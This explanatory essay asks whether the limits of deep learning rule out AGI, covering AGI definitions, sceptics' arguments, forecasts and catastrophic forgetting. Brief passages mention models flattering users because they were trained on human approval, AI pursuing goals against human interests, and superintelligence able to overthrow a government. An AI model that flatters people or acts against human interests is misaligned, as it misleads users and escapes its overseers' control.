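# Do the known limits of deep learning show that artificial general intelligence is unattainable?

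## What does it mean to say that AGI is unattainable with current methods?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that matches a well-educated adult across the range of cognitive tasks. The name distinguishes it from narrow systems such as chess programs, which may outplay every human but can do nothing else. Several large companies are trying to build AGI, mainly with a family of techniques called deep learning. Some researchers hold that these techniques cannot produce AGI. They point to defects in today's systems: neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, training on human feedback is flawed, and models learn only what is in their training data. Whether these defects show that AGI is unattainable with deep learning depends on what AGI means and on several premises that often go unstated.

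### How a large model works

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers of an image model might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features through a training procedure called gradient descent; nobody writes them by hand. The software runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates how that error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After a vast number of these steps, the weights encode nearly everything the model can do.

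Developers train a large model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses the most data. In this stage, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant. Fine-tuning then trains the same weights further on narrower material. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Some tasks need no human judge, because tests can check software and a proof checker can check a proof. Engineers call this kind of training signal a verifiable reward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements over the preceding year came increasingly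 from training after the first stage and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, but the model can still use whatever is in its current input. A user who explains the rules of an invented card game, for example, may well get a competent opponent. This is called in-context learning. The rules are lost when the session ends unless other software has saved them. Many products provide this external memory by letting the model write notes, files or database entries and later putting the relevant ones back in its input. They also connect the model to tools, such as web search and a place to run programs. "Current AI" can therefore mean either the weights alone or the weights together with their tools and notes, and some limits of the weights alone are much less clearly limits of the whole system.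 Developers can also keep training the weights after release, but new training tends to damage old abilities. Many of the sceptics rely on this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in their arguments.

### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

The definition at the head of this section comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics. To make their definition testable, they took their tests from the psychology of human intelligence, specifically the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts cognition into broad abilities based on a century of test results. They derived ten abilities from the theory, each worth ten percentage points, so that a total of 100% signifies AGI. They scored two models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

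| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
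| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores date from October 2025 and are little guide to the systems of late 2026. As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and OpenAI has since released a much stronger one, GPT-6 Astra. The method is still useful, especially the row on which both models scored zero.

In this scheme, memory retrieval concerns knowledge that a model already has, including whether it invents facts. Memory storage is the ability to learn something new and keep it. The tester might give the system a 3,000-word story, a phone number or an invented cipher, followed by 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask for the material back. The tester must ask in a new session, so that the material is no longer in the model's input, and must turn off external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual substitutes for memory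 storage "capability contortions". They argue that a very long input can stand in for memory, but that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They also argue that looking things up in a database does not replace memory of one's own experience.

It follows by arithmetic that a system with no memory storage can never score above 90%, and so can never be AGI in this sense, however well it does everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even a 90% would flatter such a system, which would suffer from a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average for the same reason and replaces it with a family of averages:

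M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here the s are the ten scores, each on a scale of 0 to 100, and p sets how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as p falls. The formula gives the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Averaging the results over the whole range from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's starting figure, one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati ran no new tests, so the scores fall because the old results are combined differently. The result also depends on how zeros are handled. If any of the ten scores is zero, the formula gives zero for every p at or below 0. GPT-5 gets 16% at p = 0 only because Fourati replaces its zero with a tiny positive number.

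Other definitions do not mention memory. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that forgot everything overnight and reread its own notes each morning would meet this definition if it still outperformed people at most such work. The same would hold for a definition by scientific output, since a proof is no less correct if its author worked from a notebook. Under either definition, a lack of stored memories would matter only if it made the work worse, which is an empirical question. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions because a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can earn billions without being intelligent. That objection applies to definitions by profit, such as the $100 billion threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly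 considered. It has less force against the charter's definition, because no narrow product outperforms people at most kinds of work.

*The Relativity of AGI*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, formally treats AGI as a relation between a system and a specified set of tasks, together with a weight for each task, a standard of performance and a budget of resources. On this view, a claim about AGI that leaves these out is undefined rather than false. The paper makes this point against claims that AGI exists or is inevitable, but it applies equally to claims that AGI is impossible.

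Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, or large organisations of people, across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ mostly in how far the AI must exceed them. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives the definition used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. It requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The report's standard for AGI is roughly the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is somewhat lower than that of a well-educated adult.

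The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters for the argument from limits. If models could know only what people already know, that would be a serious obstacle to superintelligence but much less of one to AGI, since a well-educated adult also gets nearly all of their knowledge from other people.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Even the weakest sceptical claim, that AGI is not here yet, is disputed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date years earlier. Interviewed by Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he argued that generality and level of intelligence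 are separate dimensions, and that the first large language models were already general, though not yet very good. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before the companies did, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Todd, writing some months before Astra, compared four prominent definitions and concluded that the systems of the time met none of them. Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means, so people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

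A stronger claim is that AGI is not near. Hendrycks and colleagues made a cautious version of this claim in October 2025, when they called a score of 100% unlikely within the next year because of unsolved problems, including continual learning (the ability to keep learning without losing what was learned before). Such claims are forecasts for a limited period. It is reasonable to base them on present defects, since an unsolved problem usually takes time to solve, but they leave open what happens after that period.

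The claim that AGI cannot be reached with current methods is stronger still, and different in kind. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), for example, argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". This claim involves no date, and it doesn't imply that AGI is far off, because somebody might invent a better method next year.

The claim is also stronger than the view, often confused with it, that scale alone will not produce AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a central disagreement over whether existing architectures with more data and computing power will suffice, or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. A researcher may doubt that scale is enough and still expect AGI to come from better training methods, memory and tools, all of which arguably belong to current methods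 too. Writers disagree about where the current paradigm ends. A fairly broad definition includes any large neural network that learns by gradient descent from data and feedback and runs with tools and memory.

Finally, some hold that AGI cannot be reached at all. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. If that is right, all the weaker claims follow, but the weaker claims do not establish that AGI is impossible. A model's failure on a test today is excellent evidence that AGI, by the definition behind that test, is not here. Taken alone, it is weak evidence that no model of the same kind will ever pass.

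### The form of the argument

To get from a defect in present systems to the conclusion that current methods cannot reach AGI, an argument needs three more premises. Written out in full it runs:

1. Systems built with current methods have a certain limit. (The observed limit.)
2. Nobody can remove that limit within the current paradigm. (The persistence premise.)
3. No system with the limit could count as AGI. (The necessity premise.)
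4. Nobody can get round the limit by combining systems, or by using AI to build a different kind of successor. (The no-detour premise.)
5. Therefore current methods cannot reach AGI.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its four premises are, but the premises need very different kinds of evidence. Experiments can establish the observed limit but not, by themselves, its persistence, which needs either a proof or a long record of failure by people who tried hard to remove the limit and understood why they failed. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues measured a score of zero for memory storage, but they also suggest a possible remedy, an added module that would keep adjusting the model's weights in light of experience. Their measurement does not show whether such a module can work, and the persistence premise depends on that.

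Whether the necessity premise is true depends on the definition of AGI. If the definition includes memory storage, the premise is automatically true for a system that stores nothing. Under the charter's definition, somebody has to show that the system's work suffers from the lack of storage. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) supports the premise differently, by arguing from the nature of intelligence. It holds that general intelligence is subject to several constraints, none of which reduces to another, and that good results on narrow benchmarks are no evidence that a system meets them. If such an argument succeeds, it would establish what engineers must build, but not whether neural networks can have the required properties. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* concludes that networks are "architecturally insufficient for genuine understanding". But then the necessity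 premise has to be that AGI requires genuine understanding in addition to performance, and neither the ten abilities nor the charter requires that.

A sceptic may use a strict definition of AGI to make the necessity premise true, then state the conclusion as though it held for a looser one. Suppose that models can never store memories in the way the ten-ability test requires. AGI would then be unattainable by that definition, but this wouldn't show whether such models, with notes and tools, could do most economically valuable work or most scientific research. Readers who hear that AGI is unattainable are likely to take it as a statement about work and research.

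The no-detour premise is the one most often missing. Without it, the argument shows at most that no system with the limit will itself be AGI. Current methods might still lead to AGI indirectly, through a group of models that make up for one another's weaknesses, or through models that help design a successor without the limit. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger scale, a change of paradigm, collectives of many agents, and AI that improves AI. They are discussing what comes after AGI, but collectives and AI that does AI research could in principle also come before it.

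The suction pump shows that a limit can be real and permanent without stopping people from reaching their goal. However well made, a suction pump cannot raise water more than about 10.3 metres, because atmospheric pressure pushes the water up the pipe and can support a column only that high. Miners nevertheless drained much deeper workings by setting pumps one above another, each drawing from a tank that the pump below had filled. Later engineers put the pump at the bottom and pushed the water up. For the suction pump, the observed limit and the persistence premise were both true, but the no-detour premise was false. Neural networks may or may not be like pumps in this respect, but anyone who says they are not has to give a reason other than the limit itself.

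The claim that no method can reach AGI needs a further premise, one that covers every machine anybody could ever build. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues at length against a well-known argument that a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does, because brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable. Even if the essay is right that this argument establishes nothing, refuting one argument that AGI is possible does not prove that it is impossible. Forgetting, flawed feedback and dependence on data don't supply the missing premise either, since they are properties of only one family of machines.

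## Who argues from these limits, and how strong are their claims?

Few of the researchers who point to forgetting, flawed feedback or dependence on data think that no machine could ever achieve AGI. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do, but they argue from the separate claim that no computer could model anything as complex as the human mind. Most other sceptics make claims about deep learning, language models or when AGI will arrive, and several of the best known are working on other routes to AGI.

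### The range of sceptical positions

Ibias argued in July 2025 that no method based on optimisation can yield AGI, and offered a theorem about forgetting as support. Since gradient descent is an optimisation method, this would rule out nearly everything in the current paradigm. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* reaches a similarly strong conclusion from the claim that neural networks lack genuine understanding. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, an older catalogue of criticisms, deliberately leaves out arguments about what goes on inside a machine. Its compilers asked whether unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which would transform the world whether or not the machines understood anything.

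Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet make a narrower claim, that large language models are not the route to AGI, and each favours a different route. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, favours hybrids that join neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. Chollet, who designed a well-known set of puzzles to test how efficiently a system picks up new skills, wants to combine deep learning with a search through possible programs. LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that a system must learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data. His proposed systems would still be large neural networks trained by gradient descent, so on a broad definition they belong to the current paradigm. Deep learning may therefore still lead to AGI even if he is right that language models will not.

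Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to training on a fixed stock of human text. He wants agents that act, observe the results and keep learning for as long as they run. This approach also leaves room for neural networks, and Sutton has helped develop a way to keep them from gradually losing the ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. Anyone who cites these four researchers as evidence that AGI is unattainable leaves out the alternatives they propose.

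Even an extreme claim may be only about dates. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. It argues that general intelligence requires fast, efficient learning, that current systems learn very slowly, and that scaling them up won't change this. A reader could accept all of this and still expect a better learning method to produce AGI in 2040.

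In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) calls deep neural networks "poor candidates" for AGI. This claim covers much more than language models, but it is weaker than Ibias's "cannot".

| Claim | Who makes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is extremely unlikely by the end of 2032 | *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* | AGI at a later date |
| Language models are not the route to AGI | Marcus, LeCun, Chollet, Sutton | AGI by other methods, some of them neural networks |
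| Deep networks are a poor basis for AGI | Sublime | AGI by other methods, and a small chance for deep networks |
| Optimisation methods cannot yield AGI | Ibias | AGI by methods that do not optimise |
| No machine can reach AGI | Landgrebe and Smith | Nothing |

### Sublime's case against deep networks

Sublime, a computer scientist at a French engineering school, wrote the paper in 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4. It uses "AGI" for a superintelligent agent that could do any intellectual task faster and better than a person, so its argument is about something closer to superintelligence. The claim also varies in strength, since the conclusion describes current systems as "very far" from AGI, whereas an earlier passage calls their way of learning "not compatible with the idea of AGI". Sublime (2025), published in *The AI Race* a year after the paper, reprints only the abstract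 and adds no evidence.

Sublime first argues that a network could never connect to systems outside its design, because its input and output layers have a fixed form and anyone who changes them must train the network again from scratch. But a fixed format can have a very wide range of uses. A language model that outputs only text can write commands for other software to run on any computer that accepts them. People also have a fixed set of senses and muscles, and they use instruments to reach the rest of the world. Engineers have also added image input without starting again, by attaching image-processing networks to language models that were already trained and then training mainly the connection between the two. Sublime also treats the division of AI into game players, image generators and assistants as "proof enough" that no system is general. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues tested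 a single model, GPT-5, on text, images and sound, and it earned at least some marks on all three.

Sublime's next argument is that gradient descent needs a measure of error with a derivative, and that for many tasks nobody can write one down. This is a real difficulty when the best answer is unknown, but it's smaller than it looks, because reinforcement learning works with rewards that have no derivative. In its simplest form it relies on the identity

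∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log p(a)]

where a is the model's output, p(a) is the probability that the model gave to that output, R is the reward, E is the average over many tries and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The software differentiates only the probability, so the reward can be as crude as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and one of Sublime's own examples, improved in this way by playing against itself. AlphaGo also combined its networks with tree search, a technique from an older branch of AI, which counts against Sublime's further claim that learning by gradient descent has no place for symbolic methods.

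The most ambitious argument concerns systems that improve by training repeatedly on their own output. Sublime defines a quantity L, which measures how far a trained system's competence reaches beyond its examples. L is positive if the system generalises, zero if it can handle only what it has already seen, and negative if it fails even at that. Let S be the number of training examples relative to the complexity of the model. Among the "known properties" of L, Sublime lists these two:

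∂L/∂S ≥ 0, and L → 0 as S → ∞

Sublime concludes that each round of training will bring a smaller gain, until improvement stops.

Taken literally, the two properties rule out generalisation. If L never falls as S grows, and ends at zero, it can never have been above zero. But networks do generalise, and Sublime's own first scenario starts from a positive L. Letting L rise and later fall could repair the argument, but the conclusion still wouldn't follow, because gains that shrink towards zero can add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes any number. Even if improvement stops, the argument gives no reason to think that it stops below human level. By Sublime's account, AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed about 15 million games against itself to play decently. After roughly 200 million more, no human or earlier program could compete with it.

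Sublime limits the argument to a fixed architecture, and answers the objection that the architecture could be changed by saying that training would then have to start again. Retraining is expensive but not prohibitive, since developers routinely train new models from scratch.

### The AAAI survey

Evidence for a sceptical consensus usually comes from one survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, ran it for a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded, about a fifth of them students. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with universities and 19% with corporate research, and slightly more than half were in North America. In the result that made the news, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

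The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). In the chapter on embodied AI, AAAI warns of bias from this self-selection.

The wording matters more than the sample. Respondents who chose "unlikely" could still see a chance of one in five or one in ten, which no one who believed in a proof of impossibility would allow. "Scaling up" is also narrower than the current paradigm, which has room for new training methods and better forms of memory. Many respondents seem to have thought symbolic techniques were missing, since 61.8% of those who answered on reasoning estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. According to The Decoder's *Most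 AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel itself listed shortcomings in long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events. The panel treated such gaps as research problems. In its chapter on embodied AI, it even reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building embodied agents that match or exceed human performance.

Press coverage dropped some of this caution. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "unlikely" with "dead end" and attributed the view to scientists in general rather than to three-quarters of respondents. It also referred to large language models instead of "current AI approaches".

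### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The survey dates from early 2025 or before, and some prominent forecasts have changed a lot since. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that developers do not deliberately slow down. They define this, roughly, as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

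Their main reason was a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then extrapolated from the new figure and from other trends, and most of their methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. They admit that the modelling may contain errors and that they do not know why the earlier model was wrong.

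A great deal therefore depends on one uncertain estimate for one company. The group's forecasts have also been both too fast and too slow. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others described a rapid rise to superintelligence in a scenario published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's figures for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Their more recent model then underestimated the pace of progress.

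The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a more telling test of the argument from limits because he accepts one of the limits. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he repeated a point he had been making for a year and a half, that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. But he rejects the no-detour premise, because if models with this defect are good enough at AI research, they can speed up the work that leads to models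 without it.

Others are less sure about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, on the current trajectory. Erdil is the most sceptical of the three, but even his forecast contradicts the claim that AGI is unattainable.

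### What expert opinion can add

Lifland and colleagues' lowest probability for AI better than top experts before 2028 is 350 times the forum post's upper limit on the probability of AGI by the end of 2032. Their different definitions explain only part of the gap. At least one side is badly wrong, and counting experts cannot show which.

People who have spent years on continual learning know which remedies have failed, so their pessimism is still good evidence that the problem is hard and may take years to solve. It is much weaker evidence for the persistence premise, which also covers methods that nobody has tried yet. An expert can support an impossibility claim with a proof or a mechanism that others can check, but the claim then rests on that proof or mechanism, and the expert's reputation adds little. Likewise, an optimist's forecast of AGI in 2027 does not refute an impossibility proof,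 though it gives a reason to check the proof's assumptions.

### From technical limits to existential risk

Some writers also draw conclusions about danger from these limits. Sublime claims in the paper's abstract that deep networks are poor candidates for AGI, and that the threat from the AI race therefore lies in the limitations, uses and poor regulation of current systems. El Louadi (2025) goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that existential risk from AI, chiefly the risk of human extinction, is a speculative idea that distracts people from surveillance and from the concentration of power in a few companies.

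Part of the case rests on defects of current models, which invent facts, reproduce bias, flatter their users and are hard to align with human wishes. El Louadi calls these ordinary statistical and engineering faults, not signs of an emerging superintelligence. That is reasonable, but it does not make the faults evidence against superintelligence.

The rest of the case is that nobody has ever observed an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. El Louadi supports this with two charts. The first shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no score can exceed 100%, so gains on any exam must shrink as models approach full marks. The second chart shows model error falling along a smooth line with no sign of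 acceleration. But that line comes from combining the growth in computing power with a known formula that relates computing power to error, not from measurements, so it would have been smooth whatever the models had done.

El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near term. That absence counts against a theory only if the theory predicted an explosion by now. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), one of El Louadi's two main targets, gave 2027 as their most likely year for AGI in *AI 2027*, with somewhat later medians, so a quiet 2025 roughly matches their forecast. They also wrote a second, more hopeful ending, which fits badly with El Louadi's summary that they think disaster almost certain. METR's later estimate that AI causes a large speed-up is more direct evidence against El Louadi's argument,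 although this AI is still helping human researchers rather than improving itself unaided.

Even a proof that AGI is unattainable would remove only part of the risk that AI causes human extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways this might happen. One is that AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests, which typically presupposes AGI or superintelligence. The other is accident or misuse, which requires neither. They cite researchers who showed that an AI system for designing medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. They also examine the charge that talk of extinction is a distraction. They find no evidence that such talk caused the surge of investment in AI, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

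One of the limits, flattery, is also a reason to worry about AI. The usual argument that AI might turn against human interests starts from the difficulty of specifying what people want, and flattery is a small example. Developers wanted helpful answers, trained their models on human approval, and got models that sometimes tell users what they would like to hear. El Louadi cites the same behaviour as reassurance because it shows "excessive deference to human cues".

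## Why do neural networks forget, and can it be prevented?

Neural networks forget because old and new skills share the same weights. Suppose that a network has learned task A, and its developers now train it only on task B. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights w to w − η∇L_B, where L_B is the error on task B alone. Task A appears nowhere in this formula. For a small step, the effect on A's error is roughly:

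change in L_A ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

If similar changes to the weights reduce the error on both tasks, the product in brackets is positive, and training on B improves A as well. If the product is negative, a step that improves B makes A worse. Just after the network learns A, ∇L_A is close to zero, so the first few steps do little damage. But as the weights drift, the error on A grows, and training on B does nothing to correct it. Ordinary training avoids this by shuffling examples of all the tasks together, so that steps for A keep correcting the errors introduced by steps for B.

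The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 and named it catastrophic interference. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers in the 1990s set the broader goal of building networks that accumulate knowledge and use it to learn faster. Most of today's remedies date from 2016 and 2017.

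If shared weights are the cause, a network that used different weights for different tasks should forget nothing. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an unusual type of network that comes close to this. Each connection has an adjustable curve made of short pieces, and a training example changes only the pieces it activates. They proved that such a network forgets nothing if no piece is active for both the old and the new task, and that their upper limit on forgetting rises with the overlap. The network learned five sets of binary sums, similar to the sums of 1989, one after another with almost no forgetting. With decimal sums it did forget, though less when the pieces were shorter. It also forgot when it learned to classify images, and so did language models fitted with similar components, because complex tasks overlap much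 more.

The usual measure of forgetting compares a network's best earlier accuracy on a task with its accuracy at the end:

forgetting = average over earlier tasks j of (best earlier accuracy on j − final accuracy on j)

If a network's accuracy on its first task falls from 98% to 40% by the end of training, its forgetting on that task is 58 percentage points. Average forgetting excludes the last task because no further training follows it. A network that never learned much has little accuracy to lose, so low average forgetting is meaningful only if the network is also accurate.

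### Remedies and their costs

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes important weights harder to change. While the network learns task B, the software minimises:

L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the value of weight i after task A, and F_i (the Fisher information) estimates how strongly the network's answers on task A depend on that weight. The penalty works like a set of springs, stiffer for the weights that matter more, and λ sets their overall strength. If λ is too small, the network forgets A, and if it is too large, the network can't learn B. The method also treats each weight separately, although a network's behaviour depends on combinations of weights.

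Replay is a simpler method, in which developers store some old examples and mix them with the new ones so that the gradient reflects both tasks again. It requires storage and repeated training, both of which grow as the network learns more tasks. The old data may also be private or unavailable, which is a common problem when fine-tuning a model that another company trained.

Developers can also add a new group of weights for each task. This protects the old weights completely, but the network keeps growing. A hypernetwork avoids this growth by generating each task's weights from a short description of the task, but the system has to be told, or work out, which task it is doing.

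In *Context Channel Capacity*, Cheng (2026) compared these methods on Split-MNIST, a standard test that uses images of handwritten digits. The network first learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. At the end it must recognise all ten digits.

| Method | Forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.1% | 18.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.6% | 18.9% |
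| Training the network to imitate its own earlier outputs | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Replay | 12.5% | 85.9% |
| Hypernetwork (weights generated for each task) | 0% | 98.8% |

An accuracy of 18.7% is about what a network scores if it can classify only the last of the five pairs of digits. Elastic weight consolidation made no real difference here, although it does much better in easier versions of the test, where the network is given the pair of digits each image belongs to. Replay worked well, but it used 200 stored images per task, a fifth of the training data.

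The hypernetwork's 0% forgetting is not evidence that it can learn tasks in sequence. Cheng trained it on a random mix of all five tasks throughout, so it never had to learn a new task after training on an old one had ended. Cheng also gave it the identity of each task as an input, and its accuracy fell to 1.2% when that identity was wrong. A second version, which inferred the task from the images, also had 0% forgetting, but Cheng trained it on all the tasks together too.

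The test was also very small. Cheng used 500 training images per digit, less than a tenth of the full collection, and ran each method four times. The network that learned by plain training had about 235,000 weights, while large language models have billions and start with broad knowledge from pretraining. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much large language models forget.

### How much language models forget

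Several early studies of fine-tuning found serious forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension declined as fine-tuning continued. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined more. In the same experiments, scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell by about 10%.

Models trained in the normal way have done better. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 commonly used combinations of model and training method, testing each model on 12 public benchmarks before and after training. They scored every question separately because a model that learns one president's name and forgets another's has forgotten something, even if its average score stays the same.

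Lucky guesses complicate this count. On questions with k options, a model that guesses evenly gets one answer right by luck for every k − 1 it gets wrong. If its overall accuracy is a, then lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all its answers. Harmon and colleagues therefore estimate the share of questions that change from right to wrong by chance alone as:

[(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

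They subtract the share expected by chance from the observed share. Otherwise, a model that guessed at random on two-option questions both before and after training would seem to have forgotten a quarter of them.

Most of the training methods caused low to moderate forgetting. Losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while training on reasoning often brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models usually forgot less, contrary to the earlier trend. Narrow training gave the clearest bad results, with models trained heavily on code forgetting a lot and gaining little elsewhere. Averaging the weights of the old and new models, a popular remedy, did not reliably help.

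Some of this apparent forgetting was not a loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that put a correct answer inside a program, or that replied with a number when the test required a letter. A failed test therefore cannot show whether a model has lost a fact or only stopped producing it in response to that prompt. Some writers nonetheless treat forgetting as permanent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes the old knowledge as "destroyed" and says that only retraining can restore it, which must sometimes be true.

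### Training that stays close to the original model

The amount of forgetting also depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from rewards. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to teach a language model with 3 billion weights mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models under different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well, and measured forgetting on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning they fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with marked forgetting.

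Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far training has shifted the model's answers on the new task:

KL = Σ p₀(y) log[p₀(y)/p(y)]

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave to an output y, p(y) is the probability after fine-tuning, and the sum covers all possible outputs. A curve based on this number alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the image network, which may be one reason why penalties on weight changes often work less well than hoped.

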